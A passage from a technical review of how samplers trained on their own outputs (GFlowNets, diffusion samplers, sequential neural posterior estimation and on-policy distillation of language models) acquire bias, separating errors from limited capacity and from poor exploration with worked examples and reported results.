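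Off-policy training was nearly perfect in the Bayesian network experiments, which seems to contradict this result. But the two sets of experiments used very different off-policy samples, as well as different losses and tasks. A replay buffer holds objects that training has already reached, while a uniform policy often samples objects that are improbable under the target. Neither result shows that on-policy or off-policy training is better in general.

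A network can estimate rewards well and still sample badly because an error in one step affects everything that follows. Suppose a sampler makes ten left-or-right choices and all 1,024 outcomes should be equally likely. If it goes left 60% of the time at the first choice, it misplaces 10% of the total probability. The same error in one of the 512 states before the last choice misplaces only about 0.02%. *When do GFlowNets learn the right distribution?* (Silva and colleagues, 2025) studies such errors more generally. Hu and colleagues describe it as an analysis of how violations of flow balance affect the generated distribution.

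Atanackovic and Bengio also trained samplers on a 64 by 64 grid by choosing finished objects in various ways and working backward from them. On the hardest reward function, the best training distribution depended on how they measured the error. Training distributions that included the network's own sampling probabilities gave the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, which depends mostly on probable objects. Uniform samples gave one of the lowest average errors in log-probability, which counts every object equally. This trade-off would be expected from a capacity-limited sampler, but unfinished training could also produce it, and the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

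Training on a fixed set of graphs and holding out the rest revealed a more surprising bias. As the training set grew, the held-out graphs with the highest rewards took up more of the sampler's total probability, although better training data should have brought the sampler closer to the target. Trajectory balance allows this because the estimate of the partition function is free to change. Suppose the training graphs should have 90% of the probability but the estimate is ten times too high. The loss on all of them is zero if the sampler gives them 9%, which leaves 91% for graphs it never trained on.

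The sampler trained with trajectory balance still ranked the held-out graphs well, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96 with the correct order on the three tasks. So a sampler can rank outcomes almost correctly and still give the best ones far too much probability. The held-out graphs never appeared in training, so this is another exploration failure rather than evidence of limited capacity. But the direction of the error is surprising, because nothing in the loss favors extra probability on high-reward graphs.

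### States that a network cannot tell apart

da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, describe a capacity limit that remains however wide or deep the network is. Building on the 2025 paper by Silva and colleagues, they consider graph networks that represent each node using information passed along the edges. If two nodes have the same kinds of neighbours, whose neighbours are also of the same kinds, and so on, the network gives them identical representations.

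In a ring of six nodes, every node has two neighbours, each of which also has two, so the network represents all six in the same way. If it scores a possible new edge using only the representations of its two ends, every new edge gets the same score. But connecting nodes two steps apart creates a triangle, while connecting opposite nodes creates two squares. Suppose the sampler has to choose between one edge of each kind, with rewards of 9 and 1. The correct probabilities are 90% and 10%, but the network must give each edge 50%.

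In this case, the network has only one possible answer, so its error is the same under every training distribution. This error is a content-dependent bias that on-policy training neither causes nor corrects.

The training distribution starts to matter if the network confuses two whole states. A network of this type also can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both has exactly two neighbours. If the sampler should stop with probability 0.9 at the ring and 0.5 at the triangles, it has to use the same probability for both. As with the two skies, the compromise depends on how often each state appears in training. Da Silva and colleagues call such confusion "near state aliasing" and discuss it separately from insufficient exploration.

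They remove this limit by giving each node a random number as an extra input. The six nodes of the ring then differ, so the network can score their edges differently. Da Silva and colleagues prove that with random inputs, suitable graph networks can approximate any target distribution over graphs built edge by edge, to any accuracy and with probability as close to one as desired. The 2025 paper instead gives the policy information about the graph each step would produce. That works for the ring, since only the graph with the triangle has a node whose two neighbours both have three edges, but da Silva and colleagues consider it computationally demanding.

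Both remedies change what the network can represent, so they can reduce one error without increasing another. The mathematics establishes the limit and the remedy, but it does not show how much bias this kind of confusion causes in an ordinary on-policy run.

### Whether the remedies remove error or move it

Better training samples can remove an error that comes from poor exploration, but they can only move one that comes from limited capacity.

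Adding random steps is the simplest way to improve exploration, but distant outcomes remain rare. On the chain, a sampler that chooses at random everywhere still reaches the last state with probability $0.5^N$, and Malek and colleagues report that occasional random steps did not solve the problem. *Avoid What You Know* shows a similar weakness on its target made of rings. In the experiments of Atanackovic and Bengio, a policy that reached all graphs equally often improved the reward estimates but worsened the sampling probabilities, so some of the error moved from the estimates to the probabilities.

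Replay removed nearly all the error on Bayesian networks. The resulting distribution was close to the target over all diagrams, which would be impossible if replay had only moved the error from some diagrams to others. But a replay buffer can only return outcomes that the sampler has already produced. On the chain, it would not contain the last state until the sampler had reached it once.

An auxiliary explorer can look for new outcomes. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, train a second GFlowNet, the teacher, to find objects on which the first one, the student, has a high loss. If $h$ is the student's log-flow imbalance on a path to the object $x$, the teacher's reward is based on

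$$\log R_T(x)=\log\!\big(\eta+(1+19u)\,h^2\big)+\alpha\log R(x),$$

with the first term averaged over the paths to $x$. Here $u$ is 1 if the student sends too little flow along the path and 0 otherwise, so undersampling counts 20 times as much as oversampling by the same factor. The small constant $\eta$ keeps the logarithm finite, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers objects with a high reward. The student trains on a mixture of its own samples, the teacher's samples and replayed ones.

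Kim and colleagues prove that the two networks can settle at a point where the student is exact and the teacher draws objects in proportion to $R^\alpha$. A capacity-limited student cannot reach that point because it always has some loss left, so the teacher keeps directing training towards the remaining errors.

In the two-sky example, suppose training draws each sky in proportion to the network's current loss on it, without the factor of 20 or the student's own samples. If 99% of the skies are grey at first, the error in the logit is 0.02 for grey skies and 2.18 for hazy ones. The teacher then draws more hazy skies and, with small enough steps, training settles at equal shares, where both errors are 1.10. The largest error has halved, but the error for grey skies is 50 times what it was, and the two errors still add up to 2.197.

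Malek and colleagues use a simpler explorer, whose reward is the ordinary reward plus a multiple of the main sampler's loss. They compare it with the adaptive teacher and with sibling-augmented GFlowNets, an earlier method that rewards an explorer for novelty. The table gives the total absolute error on two-dimensional grids, which can be at most 2 and is again calculated as their error per cell times the number of cells.

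| Grid | On-policy | Sibling-augmented | Adaptive teacher | Loss-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 64 × 64 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

All three explorers removed more than 90% of the error at the two smaller sizes and at least about 90% at the largest. The differences between explorers were small compared with the variation between runs.

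Malek and colleagues add that the methods behave alike once they have found all the regions, and conclude that one could then drop the explorer and continue training on-policy. Dropping the explorer could also test whether capacity is limiting, since a sampler with enough capacity should stay accurate, whereas a capacity-limited one would tend to drift back to the compromise that training on its own samples produces.

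In another task, the objects are bit sequences that follow the rules for balanced parentheses. For sequences of 40 bits, the error in the total probability of valid sequences fell from 0.99 with on-policy training to 0.02 with the loss-guided explorer, and the number of distinct valid sequences among 16,000 samples rose from 89 to 7,746. But the loss-guided explorer did not always produce more varied samples. With 24 bits, where both methods had an error of only 0.01, it produced about 7,800 distinct sequences, compared with about 15,300 for on-policy training.

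Da Silva and colleagues instead divide the objects into groups, called strata. The sampler receives the number of a stratum as an extra input and may only produce objects from that stratum. During training, it mostly chooses strata in proportion to their estimated total reward, but it makes a small fixed share of its choices uniformly at random. Without the uniform choices, a stratum with a badly underestimated total would almost never be chosen, and its estimate might never be corrected.

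On a line of 256 states with two peaks, the ordinary sampler needed more than three times as many training steps as the method with strata to reach a comparable fit. For random sets of items, the method with strata needed less than half as many steps as the ordinary sampler, and each step took about as long. Because these results mostly concern speed, they suggest that the ordinary sampler was slow to train, rather than that its network was too small. The extra input also makes a shared network more flexible, because the network can give different answers in different strata. Any improvement could therefore reflect better coverage, more capacity or both.

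### Varying capacity and samples together

None of these experiments varies the size of the sampler and its training distribution together. Atanackovic and Bengio come closest. They trained networks of different sizes to predict rewards and found that size accounted for most of the variation in test error, but those networks were not samplers. Their experiments with different training distributions used a single network size for each type of problem.

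One could use the 72,296 graphs or the five-variable Bayesian networks to look for bias from self-chosen samples under a capacity limit. Samplers of several sizes, from far too small to nearly exact, would train in each of five ways: on-policy, with replay, with a teacher, on uniform samples, and on samples from the exact target. Distilling the exact flows into each sampler's network under the same weightings would show how well the network could fit them. This would separate error due to capacity from error due to exploration or slow training.

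The results should give the signed error for each object, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its sampling probability to its correct probability. A positive value means the sampler draws the object too often. A single divergence or average absolute error can't show which objects the sampler favours. Whitammer and colleagues compared the probability of each arrow in their Bayesian networks, but they reported the root mean square error, which removes the sign.

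The runs should also separate the effect of early samples from the effect of the initial parameters. Da Silva and colleagues did this in five runs on a grid, changing only the random seed used for sampling and keeping the initial parameters and optimizer the same. The learned backward policies differed greatly, which shows that early random choices can have lasting effects. This doesn't establish a bias in the sampled objects, because many pairs of forward and backward policies produce the same correct distribution.

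Shen and colleagues have a similar theoretical result. For a tabular GFlowNet trained on a fixed dataset, they compare the flow through different paths to a Pólya urn, where one draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the share of red eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. In their model, a path that receives more flow early tends to gain more later. This again concerns how the sampler reaches an object, so it would not by itself change how often the sampler should draw that object.

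If small on-policy samplers had signed errors that differed between sampling seeds and were largest in regions each run had rarely visited early on, this would suggest self-reinforcement. Continuing the runs with full coverage would show whether the networks could correct these errors. Errors due to capacity should shrink as the networks grow, whatever the training distribution.

Each run also needs its own error map. In the toy sampler with one adjustable number, half the runs might settle at going right 93% of the time and the other half at 7%. Their average would be 50%, so a map of average errors would show no bias in the first step, even though every sampler was badly biased.

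## Experiments on continuous posteriors

Two kinds of continuous sampler choose their own training points. Diffusion samplers usually train on their own draws, while sequential simulation-based inference uses its current posterior estimate to choose what to simulate next. Nobody can list all the outcomes of a continuous problem, so these experiments use targets with known samples, or check whether the posterior's credible regions contain the true parameters as often as they should.

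### Diffusion samplers

A diffusion sampler starts from noise and turns it into a sample in a fixed number of small steps. At each step, a network shifts the current point and the sampler adds a little fresh noise. We can compute the target density at any point, except for its normalizing constant. A fixed backward process, which gradually turns a sample into noise, serves as $P_B$. Trajectory balance then works as before, with densities instead of probabilities.

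*Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy and off-policy training on a mixture of 40 Gaussians. The components have equal weight and a standard deviation of 1, with centres placed at random between −40 and 40 in each dimension.

The off-policy runs added two sources of samples. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of points with the current sampler, copies those with high weight under the target and drops the others. A weighted buffer stores past samples and replays them in proportion to the ratio of their probability under the target to their probability under the sampler that drew them.

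The table gives the KL divergences between trajectories, averaged over five runs. (The paper reports them as bounds on the logarithm of the partition function, which is zero for this target.)

| Training | 2 dimensions: reverse KL | forward KL | 5 dimensions: reverse KL | forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy trajectory balance | 2.29 | 273 | 5.19 | 3,157 |
| With weighted buffer | 2.37 | 0.88 | 4.48 | 1,183 |
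| With sequential Monte Carlo | 1.62 | 1.06 | 10.56 | 30 |
| With both | 2.44 | 0.89 | 11.46 | 2.3 |

The on-policy samplers missed many components. In five dimensions, a sampler confined to one component would have a forward KL of about 2,600, because two centres are typically about 73 units apart and the log-density falls by half the squared distance from a centre. Two other on-policy methods, direct reverse-KL minimization and training with the log-variance loss, did about as badly, which was expected because they have the same average gradient.

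In two dimensions, on-policy training collapsed even though the sampler's network could represent a better solution, so limited capacity does not explain the collapse. With a network of the same size, sequential Monte Carlo lowered the reverse KL, which on-policy training tries to minimize, from 2.29 to 1.62. The weighted buffer also lowered the reverse KL in five dimensions. On ManyWell, a 32-dimensional target with many separate modes, it lowered both divergences, and their sum fell from about 92 to 3.5.

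In the last row, using both sources in five dimensions cut the forward KL to 2.3 but more than doubled the reverse KL. The sampler reached the components it had missed, but also produced more points that are very improbable under the target. On Funnel, a ten-dimensional target with no separate modes, the weighted buffer also lowered the forward KL, from 8.3 to 1.5, and raised the reverse KL, from 0.50 to 0.70. Limited capacity would produce this trade-off, but too little training or too few steps might too. Choi and colleagues used 256 hidden units in all of these experiments, so these results cannot distinguish between the explanations.

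In five dimensions, replaying past samples uniformly was not enough on its own to lower the forward KL. It was about 3,300, no better than with on-policy training. As with discrete samplers, a buffer can replay only what the sampler has already found.

The advantage of off-policy training was smaller when the network also received the slope of the target density. On a 50-dimensional version of the mixture, Choi and colleagues measured the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how far the sampler's points would have to move to match the target's. The distance fell from 3,904 to 3,579 with both sources of samples but rose to 4,284 with the weighted buffer alone. These networks had only 64 hidden units but also received the slope, so comparing their results with the earlier ones does not isolate the effect of network size.

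### Which modes go missing

Every on-policy run on the mixture covered too little of the target, but the runs may have missed different components. In five dimensions, the reverse KL varied by only about 0.01 between runs, while the forward KL varied by about 300. This would happen if different runs kept different components, since forward KL depends on how far away the missing components are, but we can't confirm it from the averages.

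*Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case, though with a discrete target. The Ising model is a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At the low temperature used in the paper, nearly all 576 spins point the same way, and up and down are equally likely. The sampler quickly collapsed into one of these states, and its own samples then reinforced the collapse. Because the target is symmetric between up and down, only the random starting point and early draws can determine which state the sampler collapses into. The toy sampler that settles at 93% in one direction behaves the same way.

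The loss in this experiment was a forward KL divergence, which should make a sampler cover both states. But training estimated it by reweighting the sampler's own draws, and reweighting can't restore a state missing from those draws. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by approaching the target in stages and making the weights less extreme. With their step-size parameter set to 1, a sample that would otherwise count 100 times as much as another counts only 10 times as much. The modified method learned Ising models well, so a lack of capacity probably did not cause the collapse.

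If the modes have different weights, a capacity limit can favour particular outcomes. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves this for a sampler that can produce only one of several components that don't overlap. If the sampler fits a component of weight $\pi$ perfectly, its reverse KL is $-\ln\pi$, so the best choice is the heaviest component. An imperfect fit adds the sampler's KL divergence from that component. With weights of 60% and 40%, $-\ln\pi$ is 0.51 and 0.92, so the sampler should keep the heavier component unless fitting it adds over 0.41 more divergence than fitting the lighter one. This content-dependent bias predictably favours outcomes that are probable or easy to fit. But the proof concerns the best solution, and a real run that finds the lighter component first may stay there.

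### Attempts to prevent collapse

*Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) combines a replay buffer with local search. The method occasionally moves stored samples towards nearby regions of high density, then uses the backward process to reconstruct trajectories that lead to the moved samples. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) also resets the network during training, while keeping the buffer and the partition function estimate, to counter primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience.

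*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead reweights a buffer of past samples to approximate a forward KL objective. The method outperformed earlier neural samplers on mixtures with up to 120 components. It still depends on the buffer for coverage, and the paper's bound on the bias of the estimated loss grows with the variance of the weights.

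*Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (2025) found that reverse KL gradients outperformed the log-variance loss on a range of benchmarks, but that samplers trained with them could still collapse if the learning rate was badly tuned.

### Sequential simulation-based inference

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters into data but no formula for the probability of the data. An epidemic simulator, for instance, may turn an infection rate into a map of cases. Neural posterior estimation draws many parameters $\theta$ from the prior, simulates data $x$ for each, and trains a network $q(\theta\mid x)$ to give high probability to the parameters that produced each $x$. With enough simulations, this minimizes the forward KL divergence from the posterior, averaged over the simulated data.

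If the prior is broad, most simulations look nothing like the real observation $x_o$. The sequential version tries to waste fewer of them, as *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes:

1. Draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator and train the network.
2. Give the network the real observation and use the resulting posterior estimate as the next proposal, the distribution from which to draw parameters.
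3. Simulate data for the new parameters, add them to the training set and retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The network then works for only one observation, so much of the benefit of amortization is lost. Its training data also no longer follow the prior, and the loss has to correct for this.

Suppose the infection rate is either high or low, with equal prior probability, and the observation is four times as likely under the high rate. The correct posterior is 80% for high. If the second round draws the high rate 80% of the time and trains with the ordinary loss, the network combines the proposal's odds of 4 to 1 with another 4 to 1 from the data, which gives 94%. Each round counts the same observation again, so a third round trained only on new simulations would give 98%.

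*Active Sequential Posterior Estimation for Sample-Efficient Simulation-Based Inference* (2024) distinguishes three corrections. SNPE-A lets the network learn the distorted posterior and removes the distortion afterwards. SNPE-B weights each simulation by its prior probability divided by its proposal probability. In the example, high rates get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and low rates get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which restores the correct 80%. SNPE-C builds the distortion into the loss, so the network's output is the correct posterior when its distorted version fits the simulations.

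These corrections have the same solution if the network is flexible enough, but not if its capacity is limited. With plentiful simulations and a proposal that covers the whole prior, SNPE-B's weights exactly cancel the effect of how the simulations were chosen, so even a small network has the same best fit as if it had trained on simulations drawn from the prior. SNPE-C leaves more weight on data resembling the real observation, so a small network will fit those data better and other data worse, which is desirable when only one observation is of interest.

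SNPE-C has another problem when the prior has hard limits. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2019), which introduced the method, notes that a common version of the method's loss then determines the posterior's shape but not its overall scale. The network may put some probability on parameters the prior rules out, and users have to discard those draws.

### Are the posteriors too narrow?

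A 90% credible region should contain the true parameter 90% of the time. To test this, researchers draw parameters from the prior, simulate an observation from each, and count how often the region computed from an observation contains the parameter that produced it. If this share, called the expected coverage, is only 70%, the posteriors are overconfident, usually because they are too narrow or in the wrong place. Good coverage doesn't make a posterior informative, since an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior also passes the test.

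Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured coverage on seven problems, from a toy model to gravitational waves, with simulation budgets of 1,024 to 131,072. For each budget, they trained five non-sequential networks and tested them on at least 5,000 new observations. Sequential methods needed ten new rounds for every observation, so the team tested them on 300 observations and left the two astronomy problems out of these tests because of the computation required.

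Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Sequential methods tended to be more overconfident than non-sequential ones, especially with small simulation budgets, even though their main purpose is to save simulations. Larger budgets did not guarantee good coverage.

Hermans and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may reinforce itself. If an early posterior is too narrow, later rounds rarely simulate the parameters it wrongly excluded, so the network has little chance to correct the error. A posterior that is too wide wastes simulations but still covers the right parameters, and later rounds can narrow it. This difference would explain why the error is usually overconfidence. But the experiments did not track coverage from round to round, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

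The experiments did not vary network size either. For most problems, the sequential and non-sequential posterior estimators used the same type of network with the same number of main layers, so a difference in capacity is unlikely to explain the gap between them. A capacity limit alone would not normally produce this error. Forward KL is mass-covering, so a network too simple to use all the information in the data tends to give a posterior that is too wide.

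Overconfidence also occurs without self-chosen simulations. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) found that ordinary single-round estimation was overconfident on two standard problems, one of them a predator-prey model. On two others, average coverage was closer to correct but in some cases varied substantially between runs. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points to overfitting of the posterior means. A network that has partly memorized its training parameters makes unusually small errors on them, so it may learn too small a spread. Such a network is too flexible for the available data, and using a smaller one could reduce the problem.

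Part of the error depends on the random seed. Hermans and colleagues averaged the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations and found consistently higher coverage than for a typical single network. If all five had made identical errors, averaging would have changed nothing. The comparison included only non-sequential methods. Coverage is also an average over many observations, so it can't show which parameter values a particular posterior wrongly excludes.

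*Scalable inference with Autoregressive Neural Ratio Estimation* (2023) notes, in its account of earlier benchmarks, that sequential methods can still be more accurate for a given number of simulations. Hermans and colleagues point out that a posterior that is too narrow can be just as far from the correct posterior as one that is too wide. A benchmark that measures only distance would score the two the same, but only the narrow one would lead a scientist to reject true values too often.

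### Truncated proposals

Newer methods avoid the correction by drawing from a truncated prior. *Sequential Neural Score Estimation* (2022) finds the smallest region that contains nearly all of the current posterior estimate's probability and draws parameters from the prior within it. Parameters inside the region keep their relative prior probabilities, so the correct posterior still minimizes the ordinary loss. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same idea with a pretrained network.

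The guarantee assumes that the region never excludes part of the true posterior. Suppose the region keeps 99.99% of the estimated probability, and the first round gives almost none to a range of infection rates that should have 10%. The second round will then never simulate those rates. Even a network of unlimited capacity can reach the lowest possible loss while giving them no probability, and the missing 10% goes to the remaining rates. Truncation avoids the noise and distortion that come from correcting the loss, but parameters that would have been sampled rarely are now never sampled. The resulting error is always the loss of plausible parameters, since truncation cannot add implausible ones. Which parameters are lost depends on the first round's errors, and so may vary with the seed.

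### When the simulator is wrong

All these coverage tests assume that the simulator is correct. A misspecified simulator changes the target posterior. Suppose clinics report fewer cases at weekends and the epidemic simulator leaves this out. The posterior under that simulator may favour the wrong infection rate, and a perfect sampler would reproduce the mistake. Limited network capacity leaves the target unchanged but prevents the sampler from matching it.

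A wrong simulator can also cause errors in the network's approximation, because the network trains only on simulated data and the real observation may look like none of it. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes such observations as falling where the training distribution has little or no support. Further rounds may not help, because the same faulty simulator generates the data whatever the proposal.

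*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) separates the network's error from the simulator's by comparing neural estimates with Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates. Both methods use the same simulation model, so they approximate the same posterior even if that model is wrong. Their results were essentially equal when the model was correct but differed considerably when it was not. This difference measures the network's error, while the distance between the Monte Carlo estimate and reality comes from the simulator. Neither error has a fixed sign in general, because both depend on how the real data differ from the simulations.

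*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) groups the remedies for simulator error into three classes: removing the features of the data that the simulator gets wrong, replacing the likelihood with a more robust loss, and explicitly modelling the gap between simulation and reality. All three change what the network infers or the data it uses. A larger network trained on the original simulations would still approximate the wrong posterior.

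## Experiments on language models trained on their own outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a sampler in the same sense as a GFlowNet. Each unfinished text, or prefix, is a state, and only one path leads to each finished text. For most tasks, nobody knows how probable each text should be. Distillation is an exception because a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" model whose parameters stay fixed. The teacher's probabilities are the correct ones, and they are available for every next token at every prefix. The student often has too few parameters to match them all.

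### On-policy distillation

The older way to distill is to train the student on texts that the teacher wrote. The student then never practises continuing from its own mistakes, much like a program that learns to drive only from an expert's laps. On-policy distillation repeats these steps instead:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every prefix of that response.
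3. A divergence compares the two models' probabilities at each prefix, and the loss adds up the results.
4. The optimizer adjusts the student to reduce the loss, treating the response as fixed data.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that implementations differ mainly in the third step. Some compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and some only for the student's most probable tokens. The most common variant compares them only for the token the student wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the log-ratio is ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, and training makes the token less likely.

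Two methods from 2023 started this line of work. MiniLLM used a policy gradient to minimize the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher over whole responses. Generalized knowledge distillation compared the two models token by token and could mix the student's own texts with fixed ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) credits MiniLLM with first formalizing on-policy distillation and says that the effect of a capacity gap between student and teacher remains underexplored.

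One complication in the fourth step is that token-by-token reverse KL on the student's own text generally does not follow the gradient of the reverse KL over whole responses, because it ignores how each token changes later prefixes (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*). In the toy sampler with one adjustable number, this update stops at the stable points of retraining, where the first step goes right 93% or 7% of the time. Forward KL on the same self-chosen visits has one stable point, at 50%. With fixed, even visits, both divergences give 50%. The lopsided result therefore requires both reverse KL and self-chosen visits, and an experiment that changes both at once can't show which of them matters.

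### Separating the samples from the divergence

Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the training text and the direction of the KL divergence independently. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with three runs for each setting. The best average accuracy was 72% for students trained on their own text and 73% for students trained on the teacher's. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% across all settings with forward KL, and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, where it depended heavily on the learning rate.

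Piskorz and colleagues explain the difference between forward and reverse KL through the gradients. For forward KL, the gradient for a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For reverse KL, the gradient has the student's probability as a factor. If the student gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, forward KL still pushes the token's logit up, but reverse KL hardly does. In a further arithmetic test, they gradually moved the source of the training text from teacher to student and beyond. Accuracy with forward KL stayed above 80% throughout, while reverse KL did better on text that was more likely under the student, at least at the lower learning rate.

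Accuracy is a poor measure of which answers a student leaves out. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, measured entropy instead. They proved that once training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy exactly equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence between them. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up too uncertain on average. In the example of the two skies, the correct probabilities of rain, 0.9 and 0.5, have an average entropy of 0.51. The best shared answer under forward KL is 0.70, which has an entropy of 0.61 and leaves a divergence of 0.10. Reverse KL usually makes the student too certain, but not if the student is far too small for the task. For the two skies, it gives 0.75, with an entropy of 0.56, which is still above the correct average.

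A student model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to solve mathematics problems from three larger teachers. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. Each setting had only one run, but the result counts against the common assumption that on-policy distillation narrows a model's output because the model trains on its own samples.

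Average entropy can fail to reveal that a student is missing a whole category of output. In one test, Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with forward KL, or with reverse KL on the teacher's text, switched to Spanish almost completely, but those trained with reverse KL on their own text still wrote mostly in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once a response has begun in English, even a teacher instructed to use Spanish assigns a high probability to continuing in English, so the student can match the teacher on that response without learning to start in Spanish.

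As with the toy sampler, the initial habit survived in only one of the four combinations. Lack of capacity can't explain this, since the same kind of student wrote Spanish in the other three. It is the clearest example in language models of self-chosen samples preserving a bias that the teacher's probabilities don't support, in this case a bias towards what the student already did.

Some experiments favour reverse KL. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed when it trained on its own text with forward KL, while training with reverse KL stayed stable and gave the best score on competition mathematics. Response length might explain the disagreement. The teachers in the main experiments of Piskorz and colleagues wrote only about 100 tokens per answer. When the researchers used problems with answers of about 600 tokens, reverse KL on the student's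 own text did best at the lower learning rate, though they ran each setting only once. Self-generated text also helped on a harder version of their arithmetic task, where accuracy was 10% to 15% higher than with the teacher's text under both divergences.

### What small students fail to learn

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) uses a Qwen3 teacher with 8 billion parameters and students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion. Each student trains on its own text with a one-token estimate of reverse KL. In one mode the models answer directly, and in the other they first reason at length and then have to write a marker that ends the reasoning.

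| Student | Share of teacher's accuracy, answering directly | Share of teacher's accuracy, reasoning first | Early stops that came after a correct answer | Stopping kept late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 92% | 76% | 52% | 23% |
| 1.7 billion | 74% | 46% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.6 billion | 55% | 34% | 4% | 2% |

The last two columns concern a failure that began a few steps into training, when most students that reasoned at length stopped ending their reasoning and wrote until they reached the length limit. The correct value often appeared early in these unfinished texts, but the student kept writing.

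The teacher's probabilities explain why training did not fix this. Where a student had ended its reasoning, the teacher usually gave stopping a high probability too. In a typical response that ran on, the teacher's probability of stopping never exceeded about one in ten million. Training therefore kept the stops that followed correct answers, removed the others, and did not teach the student to stop anywhere new. A student with 0.6 billion parameters had almost no stops after correct answers for training to keep.

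The students lacked training on prefixes where the teacher would have stopped. Their limited ability seldom let them reach such prefixes, and samples without them could not teach the students when to stop. The smallest students suffer most, but capacity alone does not seem to explain the problem. The students did stop when they answered directly, and a separately trained version of the smallest model still ranked the end marker first where it had stopped before distillation. Capacity and exploration seem to multiply each other here, as they do in the error bound of Hu and colleagues. A run that also trained on the teacher's complete solutions during distillation would test this. Fine-tuning on such solutions beforehand did not prevent the problem.

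Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that self-chosen samples can also trap a capacity-limited student in a bad solution. Their student can adopt only one of two policies. The good policy would make a large error in a state that it almost never enters but the bad policy enters often. On samples from the bad policy, the good policy has a higher loss because its error in that state is counted so often. A student that starts with the bad policy can therefore keep it through a long period of training. This result applies to a broad class of objectives, including forward KL on the student's text.

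They fix this by multiplying each loss by the evaluated policy's probability of reaching the prefix divided by the probability under the policy that generated it, with the ratio capped at one. If the good policy reaches a state a thousand times less often than the bad one, its error there counts a thousand times less. They also prove that texts from the teacher are enough to reach the same optimal guarantee, so a student does not need its own samples to minimize reverse KL. However, the two-policy case is an artificial worst case and doesn't measure how often real students get trapped.

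A poor result may also have nothing to do with capacity. Yang and colleagues distilled a student with 1.5 billion parameters from two different teachers. Distilling from a teacher with 7 billion parameters, trained by the same recipe as the student, changed the student's average score by 0.0 points in one run and −0.6 in another. Distilling from a teacher made by further training the student's original model raised the score by 6.1 and 4.4 points. The student could in principle match this second teacher exactly, because they have the same architecture. But the larger teacher's failure isn't clear evidence of a capacity gap, since Yang and colleagues found that the student was already uncertain in much the same places as that teacher.

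### Diversity and confidence

Several groups report that on-policy distillation with reverse KL makes students' outputs less varied. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher was quite uncertain about 18.5% of tokens, and the student about only 6.8%. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) describes a related failure: the student solves more problems on the first attempt, but its chance of solving a problem within many attempts levels off. Piskorz and colleagues compared students trained on their own text that had similar first-attempt accuracy, and found that those trained with forward KL were more likely to succeed within ten attempts than those trained with reverse KL. This is consistent with reverse KL causing students to leave out correct but less common solutions.

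Diversity falls even when the teacher and student are the same size. In self-distillation, they are the same model, but the teacher also sees a correct solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that this can amplify existing differences between equally correct answers, because the teacher judges each answer by how well it fits the solution the teacher was shown. Zucchet and Linderman found that the output could collapse entirely if the teacher changed along with the student, but not if the teacher followed slowly. When the teacher changes, the target at each point changes too, so this mechanism differs from training on self-chosen samples with a fixed target.

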